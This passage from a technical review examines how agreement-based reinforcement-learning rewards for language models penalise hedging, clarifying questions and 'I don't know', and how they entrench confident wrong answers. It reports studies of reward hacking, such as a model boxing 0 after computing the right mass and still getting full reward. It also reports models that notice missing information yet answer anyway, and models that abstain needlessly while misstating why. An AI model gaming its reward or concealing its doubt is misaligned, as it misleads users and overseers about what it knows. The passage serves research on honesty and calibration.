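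Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. In one version 507 of the questions were invalid, and in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them. The model averaged 46.2% on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 46.5% after training on the version with invalid questions, and 49.9% after training on the repaired version. Rewarding answers to the invalid questions therefore eliminated nearly all the gain. The benchmarks contain only answerable problems, so they don't measure how such training affects the model's willingness to reject a bad question.

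Agreement alone can't distinguish a bad question from a valid one that is too hard for the solver, because both can produce scattered answers. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by checking each question and its reference answer independently of the solver. On integration problems, this let it keep valid questions that the solver got wrong every time. By the third round, these made up 8.7% of its question-writer's output.

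In R-Quest, Li and colleagues' own system, the solver checks whether questions are valid. They first train it on questions labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, rewarding it for returning "INVALID" when a question is flawed and penalising it for rejecting a valid one. During self-play, the solver judges each new question nine times, and the program drops any question it judges invalid in a majority of those attempts. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.75 points above the untrained model in mathematics, while R-Zero scored 11.57 points below it. Part of this difference may come from a separate check that discourages repeated questions.

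In R-Quest, "INVALID" can win a vote. When it does, the question-writer gets a negative reward, which discourages it from writing bad questions, but the solver gets no reward from the vote. The solver's reward for rejecting bad questions still comes from the labelled examples, which Li and colleagues mix back in at a rate of 10% every round so that the solver keeps this ability.

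## Ambiguous questions and hedged answers

Answers also vary when a question has more than one right answer. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has two, because the David Niven spoof came out in 1967 and the Daniel Craig film in 2006. Suppose nine of 16 rollouts answer "2006" and seven answer "1967". Every rollout is correct for one of the films, and the model may have learned both dates. A majority vote still makes 2006 the pseudo-label, so each "2006" gets a group-relative advantage of +0.88 and each "1967" gets −1.13.

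If one of the "1967" rollouts instead gave both films with their dates, and another asked which film the user meant, these would be the most helpful responses in the group. But each would get −1.13, the same as a made-up year. A gold-label reward would score them the same way if the dataset listed only 2006, but a dataset can list both dates, while a majority vote always picks one.

Under repeated voting, one reading takes over, as in He and colleagues' theorem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a similar result and warns about cases where the most likely answer is wrong. Here the most likely answer is right, but the model loses the other one. With He and colleagues' update formula and $\beta = 1$, the share of "2006" would rise from 56% to 96% in three full rounds. Which reading survives depends partly on chance. If the model's true probabilities are 9/16 for "2006" and 7/16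 for "1967", then "1967" would lead in about 22% of fresh samples of 16 and tie in another 17%.

### Ambiguity, ignorance and the spread of answers

Ambiguity goes away when someone clarifies the question. If the user says which film they mean, the model can answer, but no clarification would help it date the stationmaster's retirement. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) measures this difference by producing several clarified versions of a question and treating disagreement between the answers to different versions as a sign of ambiguity. A majority vote doesn't make this comparison, so it can't distinguish a 9 to 7 split between two films from the same split between two guesses.

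Even a clear question can have several right answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) compare two questions on which 18 of 20 sampled answers are right. For the active ingredient in Tylenol, all 18 are acetaminophen, and agreement gives a confidence of 0.9. For a headache drug sold over the counter, six are acetaminophen and twelve are ibuprofen, and the estimated confidence falls to 0.3. Under a majority vote, the six acetaminophen answers would each get −1.22, the same as the two wrong answers.

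When questions have several correct answers, agreement becomes a less reliable measure of confidence as models learn more. On a benchmark of 12,000 questions with one to six correct answers each, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on those with six, while its confidence, measured by agreement, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Confidence fell only about a third as much for the 8-billion-parameter model, probably because it had learned fewer of the correct answers and so alternated between fewer.

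Ambiguity can also produce too much agreement. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) removed a key detail from each of 539 clear questions, so a named building might become "that building". Five models nearly always picked an interpretation and answered. Llama-3.1-8B asked for clarification or declined on 3.5% of the questions, Qwen-2.5-14B did so on 0.7%, and the other three never did. The models were told to give only a short answer, so these rates probably understate how often they would ask or decline in ordinary use. In Gemma-3-12B, uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on clear questions that the model got wrong. If 15 rollouts settle on one interpretation and one asks what the user means, the clarifying question gets an advantage of −3.87 under majority voting.

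*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates a question's ambiguity from its plausible interpretations, without sampling answers, because equivalent interpretations can yield different answers and different interpretations can yield the same one. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding information about ambiguity improved error prediction from uncertainty scores across all the models and datasets tested.

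### What extraction does to each hedge

When a model hedges without naming a second film or asking a question, its reward depends on where in the response it expresses doubt. The table is based on three assumptions: the program checks for an exact match of the text inside the box, "2006" wins with nine of 16 votes, and responses without a box stay in the group with a reward of 0.

| Response | Extracted answer | Advantage |
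|---|---|---|
| "It was 2006", with 2006 in the box | 2006 | +0.88 |
| "Probably 2006", with only the year in the box | 2006 | +0.88 |
| "2006, and I'm 60% sure", with only the year in the box | 2006 | +0.88 |
| "2006 or 1967" in the box | 2006 or 1967 | −1.13 |
| "Which film do you mean?", with no box | none | −1.13 |

A rollout that answers "probably 2006" earns the same reward as one that answers "2006". Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward either, whether or not it is accurate, so a rollout that claims 99% confidence earns as much as one that gives the same answer with 60% confidence. In one rollout, the model that Rahman and colleagues saw collapse calculated the correct mass of sucrose, 68.4 g, but then boxed 0 and still received the full reward.

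If the model puts "probably" inside the box, exact comparison treats "probably 2006" as a different answer from "2006", and it loses the vote. A parser that picks out numbers might still recover the year. A parser that keeps only the last number would count "2006 or 1967" as a vote for 1967 and "1967 or 2006" as a vote for 2006. Under exact comparison, an answer naming both years matches neither, so it wins only if enough rollouts name both in the same form.

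A clarifying question usually contains no answer to extract, and some gold-label rewards score such responses lower than wrong answers. In the gold-label baseline that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside EMPO, a wrong answer earned 0 and a response with no extractable answer earned −0.5. That rule makes sense for a mathematics problem, but on an ambiguous question it would give the model a lower reward for asking for clarification than for guessing.

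Hedges that extraction ignores can still become more or less common during training, because they tend to accompany particular answers. Suppose two of the nine "2006" rollouts and five of the seven "1967" rollouts say "probably", so 44% of the group is hedged. If training makes all the "2006" responses more likely by the same factor until no "1967" responses are left, the hedged share falls to 22%. If hedging had been more common among the "2006" responses than the "1967" ones, the share would have risen.

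GRPO's usual averaging over tokens also gives a short, flat "2006" a larger push per token than a longer hedged response with the same advantage. Training on other prompts can change the wording too, and the agreement reward doesn't correct those changes. Unscored text can even become incoherent, as it did around the boxed 1 that Shafayat and colleagues' model ended up giving. Measuring whether agreement training removes expressions of doubt would require reading whole responses, because the extracted answers would look the same.

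Certainty rewards cover the hedging words but don't always penalise them. Suppose the choice of which year to give first has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and every other token has 0.05. An answer of ten tokens that gives one date averages 0.114 nats, while an answer of 20 tokens that gives both averages 0.082. RENT would favour the answer with both dates in this example, but only because the second date is easy to predict once the first is given, so the extra words lower the average.

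### MS-TTRL and problems with several solutions

*MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how majority voting affects models when a question has several right answers. The researchers trained three small models on unlabelled puzzles with several valid solutions each. One task asks for a causal graph that explains a set of observations, another for a stack of blocks that matches a view from above, and a third for a logical expression that fits some inputs and outputs. For each task, they took the largest number of valid solutions that any problem had, sampled each trained model that many times per problem, and counted how many of the valid solutions it found.

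Their method, MS-TTRL, has the model check each distinct answer eight times, by working backwards from the answer to see whether it satisfies the problem. An answer that passes at least seven checks counts as correct, and one that passes four or fewer counts as wrong. In between, its reward is the fraction of checks it passed, and the model checks it again when the problem comes round. A correct answer $z$ that appears $n(z)$ times among $G$ rollouts earns

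$$r(z) = 0.9 + 0.1\,\frac{G}{n(z)}$$

If both *Casino Royale* dates passed the checks, each "2006" would receive a reward of 1.08 and each "1967" a reward of 1.13. The difference is small, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it, giving advantages of −0.88 for "2006" and +1.13 for "1967". These are the majority vote's advantages with the signs reversed, so the update pushes the two readings towards equal shares.

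The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy is the percentage of sampled answers that were valid, and recovery is the average percentage of a problem's valid solutions that the model found. The last column is for a comparison method that trains with correctness labels.

| Task | Accuracy, TTRL | Accuracy, MS-TTRL | Recovery, TTRL | Recovery, MS-TTRL | Recovery with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
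| Causal graphs | 99.9 | 95.8 | 36.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 |
| Block structures | 99.9 | 98.7 | 9.1 | 57.1 | 54.5 |
| Logical expressions | 84.5 | 97.0 | 26.0 | 48.0 | 46.5 |

On the block structures, the model trained by majority vote was almost never wrong, but it kept giving the same solution to each problem, so 27 attempts per problem recovered only 9% of the solutions. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test of accuracy alone. Across all the tasks and models, MS-TTRL improved recovery by an average of 19.1 points over the better of two label-free baselines.

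Rewarding the second most common answer as well doesn't make majority voting reliable. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues treated the two most common answers as correct, with a bonus for the rarer one, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on causal graphs fell from nearly 100% to 19%. When they treated the top three as correct, it fell to 1%. The second most common answer may be another correct solution or a common mistake, and vote shares alone don't distinguish them.

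MS-TTRL depends on the model's ability to check its own answers. A model can compare a causal graph with the observations in the prompt, but it can check a film's date only against its own memory. On a set of number problems, such as finding a prime in a given interval, MS-TTRL recovered 44.3% of the solutions, more than TTRL (34.4%) but fewer than the untrained model.

None of these tests measures hedging. The causal prompt requires exactly one graph, and recovery adds up solutions across separate responses. A model that answered "2006" half the time and "1967" the other half would have excellent recovery, but each user would see only one of the two dates.

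### Several answers in one response

*A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) trained models to give several answers in the same response. The models answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. To find questions with more than one answer, the researchers ran five existing search models 16 times each on 49,938 questions. Four proprietary models then judged the answers that differed from the reference, and the researchers accepted an answer if at least three judged that the retrieved evidence supported it. They found alternative answers for 19% of the questions. The researchers call the method annotation-free because nobody labelled the alternatives by hand, but it isn't label-free, since it starts from known answers and relies on outside judges.

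The reward uses an F1 score, which combines the share of listed answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the response lists. A response with at least one correct answer earns

$$r = 1 - 0.4\,(1 - F_1)$$

A properly formatted response with no correct answer earns 0.1. If the references list both *Casino Royale* dates, naming both earns 1, naming either one earns 0.87, and asking which film the user means earns at most 0.1. In the group with 14 single dates, one response with both and one clarifying question, the advantage is +0.21 for each single date, +0.91 for the response with both and −3.82 for the question. The reward therefore encourages the model to hedge by naming both dates but strongly discourages it from hedging by asking for clarification.

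The reward can also favor lists of guesses. Suppose a question has one correct answer and the model considers two candidates equally likely. Picking one earns 0.55 on average, while listing both earns 0.87. Even a list of ten candidates earns 0.67 if one of them is right. A model could therefore learn to list several answers because it doesn't know which is correct, rather than because it recognises that the question has two readings. In practice the lists stayed short, with the 7-billion-parameter model averaging 1.51 answers per question.

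That model scored an F1 of 48.1 on AmbigQA, a set of questions for which people wrote the alternative answers. A model trained on the same questions with only the original references scored 44.6. Recall, the share of valid answers listed, rose from 38.4% to 43.2%. These scores measure coverage and precision, not whether the model says it is unsure, explains which reading each answer belongs to, or asks the user to clarify.

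### Grouping answers by meaning

EMPO rewards each rollout by the share of responses with the same meaning. It groups two responses together if each implies the other. This merges "2006" with "it came out in 2006", and should also merge different wordings of an abstention, but it keeps answers about the two films separate. A strict version might also separate "probably 2006" from "2006", since the first doesn't imply the second. The hedged rollout would then be in a smaller group and get a lower reward, whereas exact matching of the boxed year would ignore the hedge.

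The rule also separates some compatible answers. Zhang, Niu and colleagues' examples include a question about where the husband of a sultan's consort died. The reference answer is Constantinople, and an alternative is the Çırağan Palace, which was in Constantinople. Dying in the palace implies dying in the city but not the reverse, so the rule puts the more exact answer in a separate group.

The same thing happens to a response that names both films, because it implies each single date but neither single date implies it. If nine rollouts answer 2006, five answer 1967, one gives both and one asks a clarifying question, EMPO's advantages are +0.80, −0.62, −2.04 and −2.04 respectively. Compared with a majority vote, this graded reward penalises the less common reading less, but it penalises the two best responses, the one giving both dates and the clarifying question, more. They would avoid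 the penalty only if EMPO's filter skipped this prompt.

A response that gives both readings is reinforced only if such responses are already common. Suppose six of sixteen rollouts name both films, two in each of three wordings, and the other ten split evenly between the two dates. Under exact matching, each two-film wording gets two votes and each date gets five, so the two-film answers lose. Grouping by meaning puts all six two-film answers in one group, which is now the largest, and each gets an advantage of +1.29.

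## Disagreement, hidden doubt and honest statements of ignorance

To admit ignorance honestly, a model has to register doubt and then express it. A model registers doubt if something measurable, such as the spread of its sampled answers or its internal activity, differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. When asked for the year of an event it can't date, a model that registers no doubt gives a made-up year, and nothing measurable shows that the year is made up. A model that registers doubt but doesn't express it may write in its reasoning that it has no record of the date and then give a year anyway.

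A model that leaves its doubt unsaid looks the same to the user as one whose doubt has been removed by training, but the two failures need different remedies. A prompt can sometimes bring out unsaid doubt, but not doubt that training has removed. Agreement rewards could cause either failure, because they reduce disagreement between rollouts and also penalise abstentions that lose the vote.

### Semantic entropy as a sign of doubt

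Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. A program draws $G$ rollouts, groups them by meaning as EMPO does, and treats the share of rollouts in each group $c_j$ as that group's probability:

$$H = -\sum_{j} p(c_j)\log p(c_j), \qquad p(c_j) \approx \frac{|c_j|}{G}$$

The result is zero when all the rollouts mean the same thing. With 16 rollouts it can reach 2.77 nats, when no two agree.

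Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use semantic entropy to detect confabulations, made-up answers that tend to change from one sample to the next. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) illustrates the idea with the capital of Canada. If the sampled answers include Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver, they are probably guesses, but if they all name Ottawa in different words, the model has probably learned the answer.

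The detector is useful but far from perfect. Li and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Before any fine-tuning, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one between 66% and 78% of the time, where chance would be 50%. One reason for the detector's errors is that models sometimes repeat the same mistake. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, about 12% of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's hallucinations were identical in all ten samples, so their semantic entropy was zero, the same as for a fact the model knows well.

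### A reward that removes the warning

EMPO trains a model to minimise this same quantity, semantic entropy. Zhang and colleagues chose it because low semantic entropy goes with high accuracy, and by their measure the training worked well, raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%. But the correlation comes from comparing different questions. When a model's answers to a question agree, it is usually because the model has learned the answer. Training it to agree on another question doesn't supply a fact it lacks.

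In the earlier question about the telephone at Llanbrynmair, five of 16 rollouts give the wrong year, 1912, four say "I don't know", and seven each name a different year. The semantic entropy is 1.92 nats. If training raises "1912" to 15 of 16 rollouts and leaves one "I don't know", the entropy falls to 0.23 nats. A detector with a threshold of 1 nat would flag the question before training and pass it afterwards, although the model has learned nothing about the telephone. The entropy would be the same if those 15 rollouts gave the correct year.

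The average EMPO reward for the group would rise from 0.19 to 0.88, which would look like steady improvement in the training log. A majority vote has the same effect on the detector without computing entropy, because it also moves probability towards one answer.

Zhang and colleagues recognise that a model could earn the reward through confident wrong answers, so EMPO skips prompts with very high or very low semantic entropy. The upper limit excludes prompts while their answers still disagree enough to serve as a warning. With a limit of 1.5 nats, EMPO would never train on the telephone question. But if ten rollouts gave the same wrong year and the other six split evenly between two more, the entropy would be only 0.92 nats, and EMPO would train the model towards the shared mistake. The lower limit stops this only once nearly all the answers agree, and by then the detector may already have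 stopped flagging the question. Training on other prompts can also make answers to a skipped question agree more.

### More votes for a wrong answer

Drawing more rollouts doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers and an odd number of rollouts. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the chance that the majority in a sample differs from the model's more probable answer. The chance $U$ of a wrong pseudo-label is then

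$$U = B + (1-2B)V$$

When the more probable answer is right, $U$ equals $V$, which shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. When it is wrong, $U$ equals $1-V$, so a larger sample makes a wrong label more likely. For example, if each rollout has a 40% chance of being correct, a single rollout is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote over 15 rollouts is wrong 79% of the time, and a majority vote over 65 is wrong about 95% of the time. This happens because extra votes identify the model's preferred answer more reliably, and here that answer is wrong. With more than two answers, a large enough sample will also settle on the most probable one, whether or not it is right.

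In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct initially got only 0.8% of its sampled answers right on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. During majority-vote training, nearly all the pseudo-labels remained wrong and accuracy fell to zero, while the average vote share of the leading answer rose towards 1. When the leading answer has nearly all the votes, semantic entropy is close to zero, so the detector would have given almost no warning on problems the model consistently got wrong.

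One of their safeguards could make such an error harder to undo. When all the rollouts for a prompt agree for the first time, the program stores them. If a later majority gives a different answer, the program discards the new vote and trains the model on the stored responses. This helps the model keep correct solutions, and on the MATH500 problems it raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's final accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%. But if the stored answer were "1912" and the model later answered "I don't know" in most rollouts, the rule would train it to say "1912" again.

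Gold-label training can also make a model overconfident. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on problems with known answers and tested it on AIME 2024. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence, measured only over cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper defines confidence as the probability of the whole sequence, which would be almost zero for a long solution, so the reported values probably come from a length-adjusted version.

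Rewarding correctness alone allows a model to put all its probability on a single response but doesn't require it, because any spread across several correct responses scores just as well. Ma and colleagues argue that this collapse must happen, but their proof shows only that it is one of the outcomes that maximize the reward.

### Using disagreement to decline

Disagreement can also help a model abstain without any further training. Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, do this with a data structure called a consensus graph, or ConGr. The method has four steps:

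1. The model gives five responses to the same prompt.
2. An alignment algorithm borrowed from bioinformatics finds the stretches of text that all five share.
3. A second language model compares the passages in between and merges those that mean the same thing.
4. The program keeps only text that appears in at least a chosen fraction of the responses. The second model then repairs the grammar, or abstains if what remains is too fragmentary.

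Ghosh and colleagues tested this on several kinds of queries that call for a refusal, with 250 queries of each kind. Some rest on a false premise, and others ask for scientific references that support an incorrect claim. The table compares the average of the five original responses with the result of keeping only text found in at least half of them.

| Model and task | Queries answered | Hallucination score |
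|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, false premises | 25% → 11% | 0.17 → 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, false premises | 62% → 27% | 0.46 → 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, scientific references | 76% → 11% | 0.66 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, scientific references | 28% → 8% | 0.26 → 0.07 |

Ghosh and colleagues report that the method increases abstention by up to 56%. For the false-premise queries, that figure is the relative fall in the number of answers from Qwen2.5-72B, whose abstention rate rose from 75% to 89%. The graph seems to matter, because when another model wrote up the consensus of the five responses instead, the share of these queries that got an answer rose to 33%.

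Every query in these tests called for a refusal, so a program that always refused would get a perfect score. A separate test on biographies suggests that the method is more selective. On average, 68% of the claims in Qwen2.5-72B's biographies were true. With a lower threshold of 30%, the method abstained on people whose original biographies averaged only 31% true claims.

The method relies on disagreement among responses, which agreement training removes. Suppose the program keeps a year only if at least three of five responses give it. If each response has a 5/16 chance of giving "1912", that year passes the test 18% of the time. If the chance is 15/16, it passes 99.8% of the time, and the final answer presents it as a consensus.

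Li and colleagues do the opposite and train models to give more varied answers, so that errors are easier to detect. In one version, they fine-tune the model on several rewordings of each correct answer. In another, they train it to prefer a varied list of rewordings to a repetitive one. Only the wording varies in the training data, but semantic entropy rose most on questions the model got wrong. This is probably because a model can reword a fact it has learned without changing the meaning, but when it hasn't learned the fact, its answers vary in meaning as well as wording.

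With the detector's threshold set to pass 80% of correct answers, training on varied rewordings reduced the share of hallucinations the detector missed from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. Variety doesn't account for all the gains in detection, because ordinary fine-tuning improved the detector more than fine-tuning on varied rewordings did for LLaMA3-8B on NQ-Open. Training on varied rewordings also lowered LLaMA3-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 69.3% to 60.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it further, to 55.5%, while the preference version alone left it almost unchanged.

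This training needs correct answers to reword, so it isn't label-free. Using an agreement reward afterwards would probably undo some of the benefit, because it would again teach the model to repeat itself.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

A model can detect that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Gu and colleagues call this the detection-to-abstention gap. They tested two reasoning models on questions with missing information and used a language model to judge whether the reasoning in each response recognised that something was missing. They then checked whether the model abstained in its final answer.

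| Model and condition | Recognised the gap | Abstained | Abstained after recognising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| With a prompt to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| With a prompt to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |
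| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% |

When the original models recognised that information was missing, they still answered about 60% of the time. A prompt telling them to check whether they had everything they needed, and to say so if they didn't, raised the DeepSeek model's recognition rate by only 11 points but nearly tripled its abstention rate. Much of the doubt must therefore have been present without the prompt. For Qwen3, the prompt also improved recognition considerably.

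Gu and colleagues give two different recognition rates for Qwen3 after ordinary reinforcement learning, 69.4% in their main table and 77.8% in the text. The model would have abstained in about 92% of the cases it recognised if the lower rate is correct, or about 82% if the higher one is. This training rewarded abstention directly, so the results don't indicate what an agreement reward would do.

An agreement reward is based only on final answers, even when the reasoning identifies a problem with the question. Suppose a model generates 16 rollouts for the blackboard problem without its premise. In seven of them, the reasoning identifies the missing premise. Three of these abstain, two answer 7, and two give other numbers. Of the other nine, six answer 7 and three give other numbers. The answer 7 wins with eight votes, so the full reward goes to every rollout that gave it, including the two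 that identified the missing premise.

If training made all eight winning rollouts more likely by the same factor until the model produced no others, abstention, the honest answer, would fall from 19% to zero. Recognition of the problem in the reasoning would fall from 44% to 25%, because rollouts that noticed the problem were less likely to give the winning answer. If every rollout that gave 7 had first noted the missing premise, training would have made such notes more common while still eliminating abstention.

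### Telling hidden doubt from lost doubt

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every rollout, semantic entropy can't distinguish hidden uncertainty from no uncertainty, because the final answers agree in both cases. Other measurements taken after agreement training could distinguish them.

| Measurement | If the model hides its doubt | If it has lost its doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of final answers | Low on many questions it gets wrong | Low on many questions it gets wrong |
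| Reasoning on unanswerable questions | Still mentions what is missing | No longer mentions it |
| A prompt that invites "I don't know" | Abstention returns, mainly where answers are wrong | Abstention stays rare, or returns equally on right and wrong answers |
| A probe of internal activity | Still separates right answers from wrong ones | Does little better than chance |

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. An evaluator would have to train a new probe after the agreement training, since the model may then represent the same doubt differently. The right and wrong answers used to train the probe should also come from similar questions. Otherwise the probe could learn that questions about Welsh post offices are harder than questions about capital cities, and it would be a poor measure of the model's doubt on a particular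 question.

Each test needs a measurement of the original model on the same questions, including some it answered correctly. A copy trained on gold labels would help separate the effect of the agreement reward from that of reinforcement learning itself. The results may not fully match either column. For example, a model might stop mentioning missing facts in its reasoning while a probe can still detect doubt, which would then be absent from both the written reasoning and the answer.

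A developer could also keep the model from before agreement training and treat disagreement among its answers as a warning. Li and colleagues report that semantic entropy computed from their fine-tuned models also helps detect hallucinations in the original models' answers. If the reverse is also true, a spread of different years from the earlier model could cast doubt on "1912" even after the trained model gives that answer every time. This check would still miss errors that the earlier model already repeated consistently.

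### "Unknown" on questions a model can answer

More abstention doesn't always mean more honesty. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an extra option to 1,000 true-or-false questions that had definite answers. The questions came from two logic datasets, FLD and FOLIO, in which a model has to decide whether a conclusion is true given some statements. The paper first appeared in July 2025, and a later version reports tests of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

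With the extra "Unknown" option, average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose that option 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano chose it on 69.4% of the FLD questions. The option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where accuracy never fell by more than 4.2 points.

Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" worked almost as well. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention and that models may be imitating its surface form. But one response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. A model that really was unsure might also use whatever option remained after true and false.

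To test whether the models could have answered when they chose "Unknown", Ling and colleagues asked the same questions again without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about a third of the answers. Many of these abstentions therefore withheld a correct answer, but it is too strong to claim that the models could have answered the rest. Whether a model should answer also depends on the penalty for errors. At 66% accuracy, answering is better on average than abstaining unless the penalty for a wrong answer is at least about twice the reward for a right one.

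The models' stated reasons for abstaining were less accurate than their doubt. Ling and colleagues asked them to attribute each abstention either to their own inability or to a question that couldn't be answered. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every question had an answer. Some of this may come from the meaning of "Unknown" in logic. Both datasets also contain questions, left out of this test, for which "Unknown" is the correct label. A model that chooses it may therefore be giving a wrong answer to the logic problem, that the statements don't settle the conclusion, rather than admitting ignorance.

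In 40.6% of these abstentions, an automatic check found that the model's reasoning had reached the correct conclusion before it chose "Unknown". Gu and colleagues found the reverse gap, where doubt appears in the reasoning but not in the final answer. The check is imperfect, because it failed to recover the correct label from about a third of the reasoning traces even when "Unknown" wasn't an option.

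An agreement reward could make unnecessary abstention more common, because a fixed label such as "Unknown" is always worded the same way, so its votes aren't split between different phrasings. If "Unknown" kept winning the vote on a question whose answer is "true", abstention and agreement would both rise while the model became less likely to report what it had worked out.

### An impossibility theorem about "I don't know"

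In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues that three apparently separate findings, two experimental and one mathematical, all point to calibrated abstention, in which a model declines to answer when its chance of being right is too low. Yin and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to call tools they didn't have, even when the training contained only mathematics. Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found that when a program flagged sensitive passages for revision, large models rewrote them, while small models cut so much that the text was no longer useful. The third finding is a theorem that Bastounis and colleagues published in 2024.

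The theorem is about systems that reason consistently. Such a system, if it solves a task correctly, must also solve every equivalent wording of it from a list that a computer could generate. Ravikumar reports that any such system that always answers will be wrong infinitely often on certain classes of problems, including some in basic arithmetic. To be consistent and never wrong, it has to compute an implicit "I don't know" function that determines when it should give up.

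Ravikumar concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because they don't reason as consistently as it requires. Agreement training does little to make them more consistent, because it rewards giving the same answer across rollouts for a single wording. A model that always answers "1912" to one wording might name another year when someone rephrases the question. The theorem also assumes that correct solutions carry over between wordings, whereas an agreement reward is equally high when the shared answer is wrong.

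Even if a system met the conditions and was wrong infinitely often, users might rarely see errors. A system that failed on one question in a billion would still fail infinitely often over an endless supply of questions. Ravikumar also acknowledges that practical methods, such as declining to answer below a confidence threshold, don't compute the function in the theorem. The theorem therefore shows that a certain ideal system would need to abstain, but not that a particular reward or benchmark would make a real model abstain at the right times.

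Ravikumar nevertheless concludes that benchmark reform is necessary, though not sufficient, to close the gap that the theorem identifies. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which concerns what a system must compute. A developer could train a model to abstain and test it privately without any change to public leaderboards. Ravikumar takes a version of this objection seriously, and says that benchmark reform would become a complement instead of a prerequisite if training without new scoring rules brought errors below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark.

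The argument about incentives is stronger and doesn't need the theorem. When wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has the higher expected score. But Ravikumar goes too far in claiming that such rewards select against declining to answer across the whole training distribution. GRPO with gold labels produces no update on a question that every rollout gets wrong, and an agreement reward favours declining whenever abstentions win the vote.

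Ravikumar also proposes another test, in which a method that fixed all three problems without any form of abstention would refute the claim that the three findings converge on abstention. The claim would be hard to refute this way, because one of the problems, used in place of the theorem, is the drop in abstention that *AbstentionBench* measured in reasoning models. A method could hardly reverse that drop without making models abstain more.

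Ravikumar also rescores published results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to show how much the ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right, got 19.6% wrong and declined to answer the rest. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, GPT-4o scores −22.6 and Claude 3 Haiku −14.5. A program that always abstained would score zero and beat every model in the comparison.

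Ravikumar wants evaluators to guard against empty abstention by reporting results at several penalties for wrong answers and checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on the questions it answers. This would expose a model that is overconfident in its answers, but it wouldn't show whether Claude 3 Haiku could have answered any of the questions it declined. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask those questions again without allowing the model to abstain, as Ling and colleagues did.

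## Rewards that leave room for abstention

The word "abstain" has two meanings in proposals for repairing agreement rewards. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, the training program abstains when the rollouts disagree too much, which means it doesn't treat any answer as correct and withholds the reward. Other researchers teach the model to say "I don't know". These are separate repairs, because a program that withholds every doubtful reward can still produce a model that answers every question.

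On the earlier question about the telephone at Llanbrynmair, the model gives the wrong year 1912 in five of 16 rollouts, answers "I don't know" in four, and gives a different wrong year in each of the other seven. Under a majority vote, each abstention gets an advantage of −0.67. The calculations below assume that the program counts all four abstentions as the same answer.

### Withholding the reward when votes are split

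SCRL (Selective-Complementary Reinforcement Learning, March 2026), the method in *What If Consensus Lies?*, treats the leading answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It labels an answer wrong if the answer has less than 12.5% of the votes and its rollouts have at least the group's average token entropy. The entropy condition exempts rare answers that the model gave confidently from this label, since they may be correct.

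Let $p(a)$ be the vote share of answer $a$, $\bar H(a)$ the average entropy of the rollouts that gave it, and $\bar H$ the average for the group. With $y^+$ for the answer treated as correct and $N^-$ for the set marked as wrong, a rollout with answer $a_i$ earns

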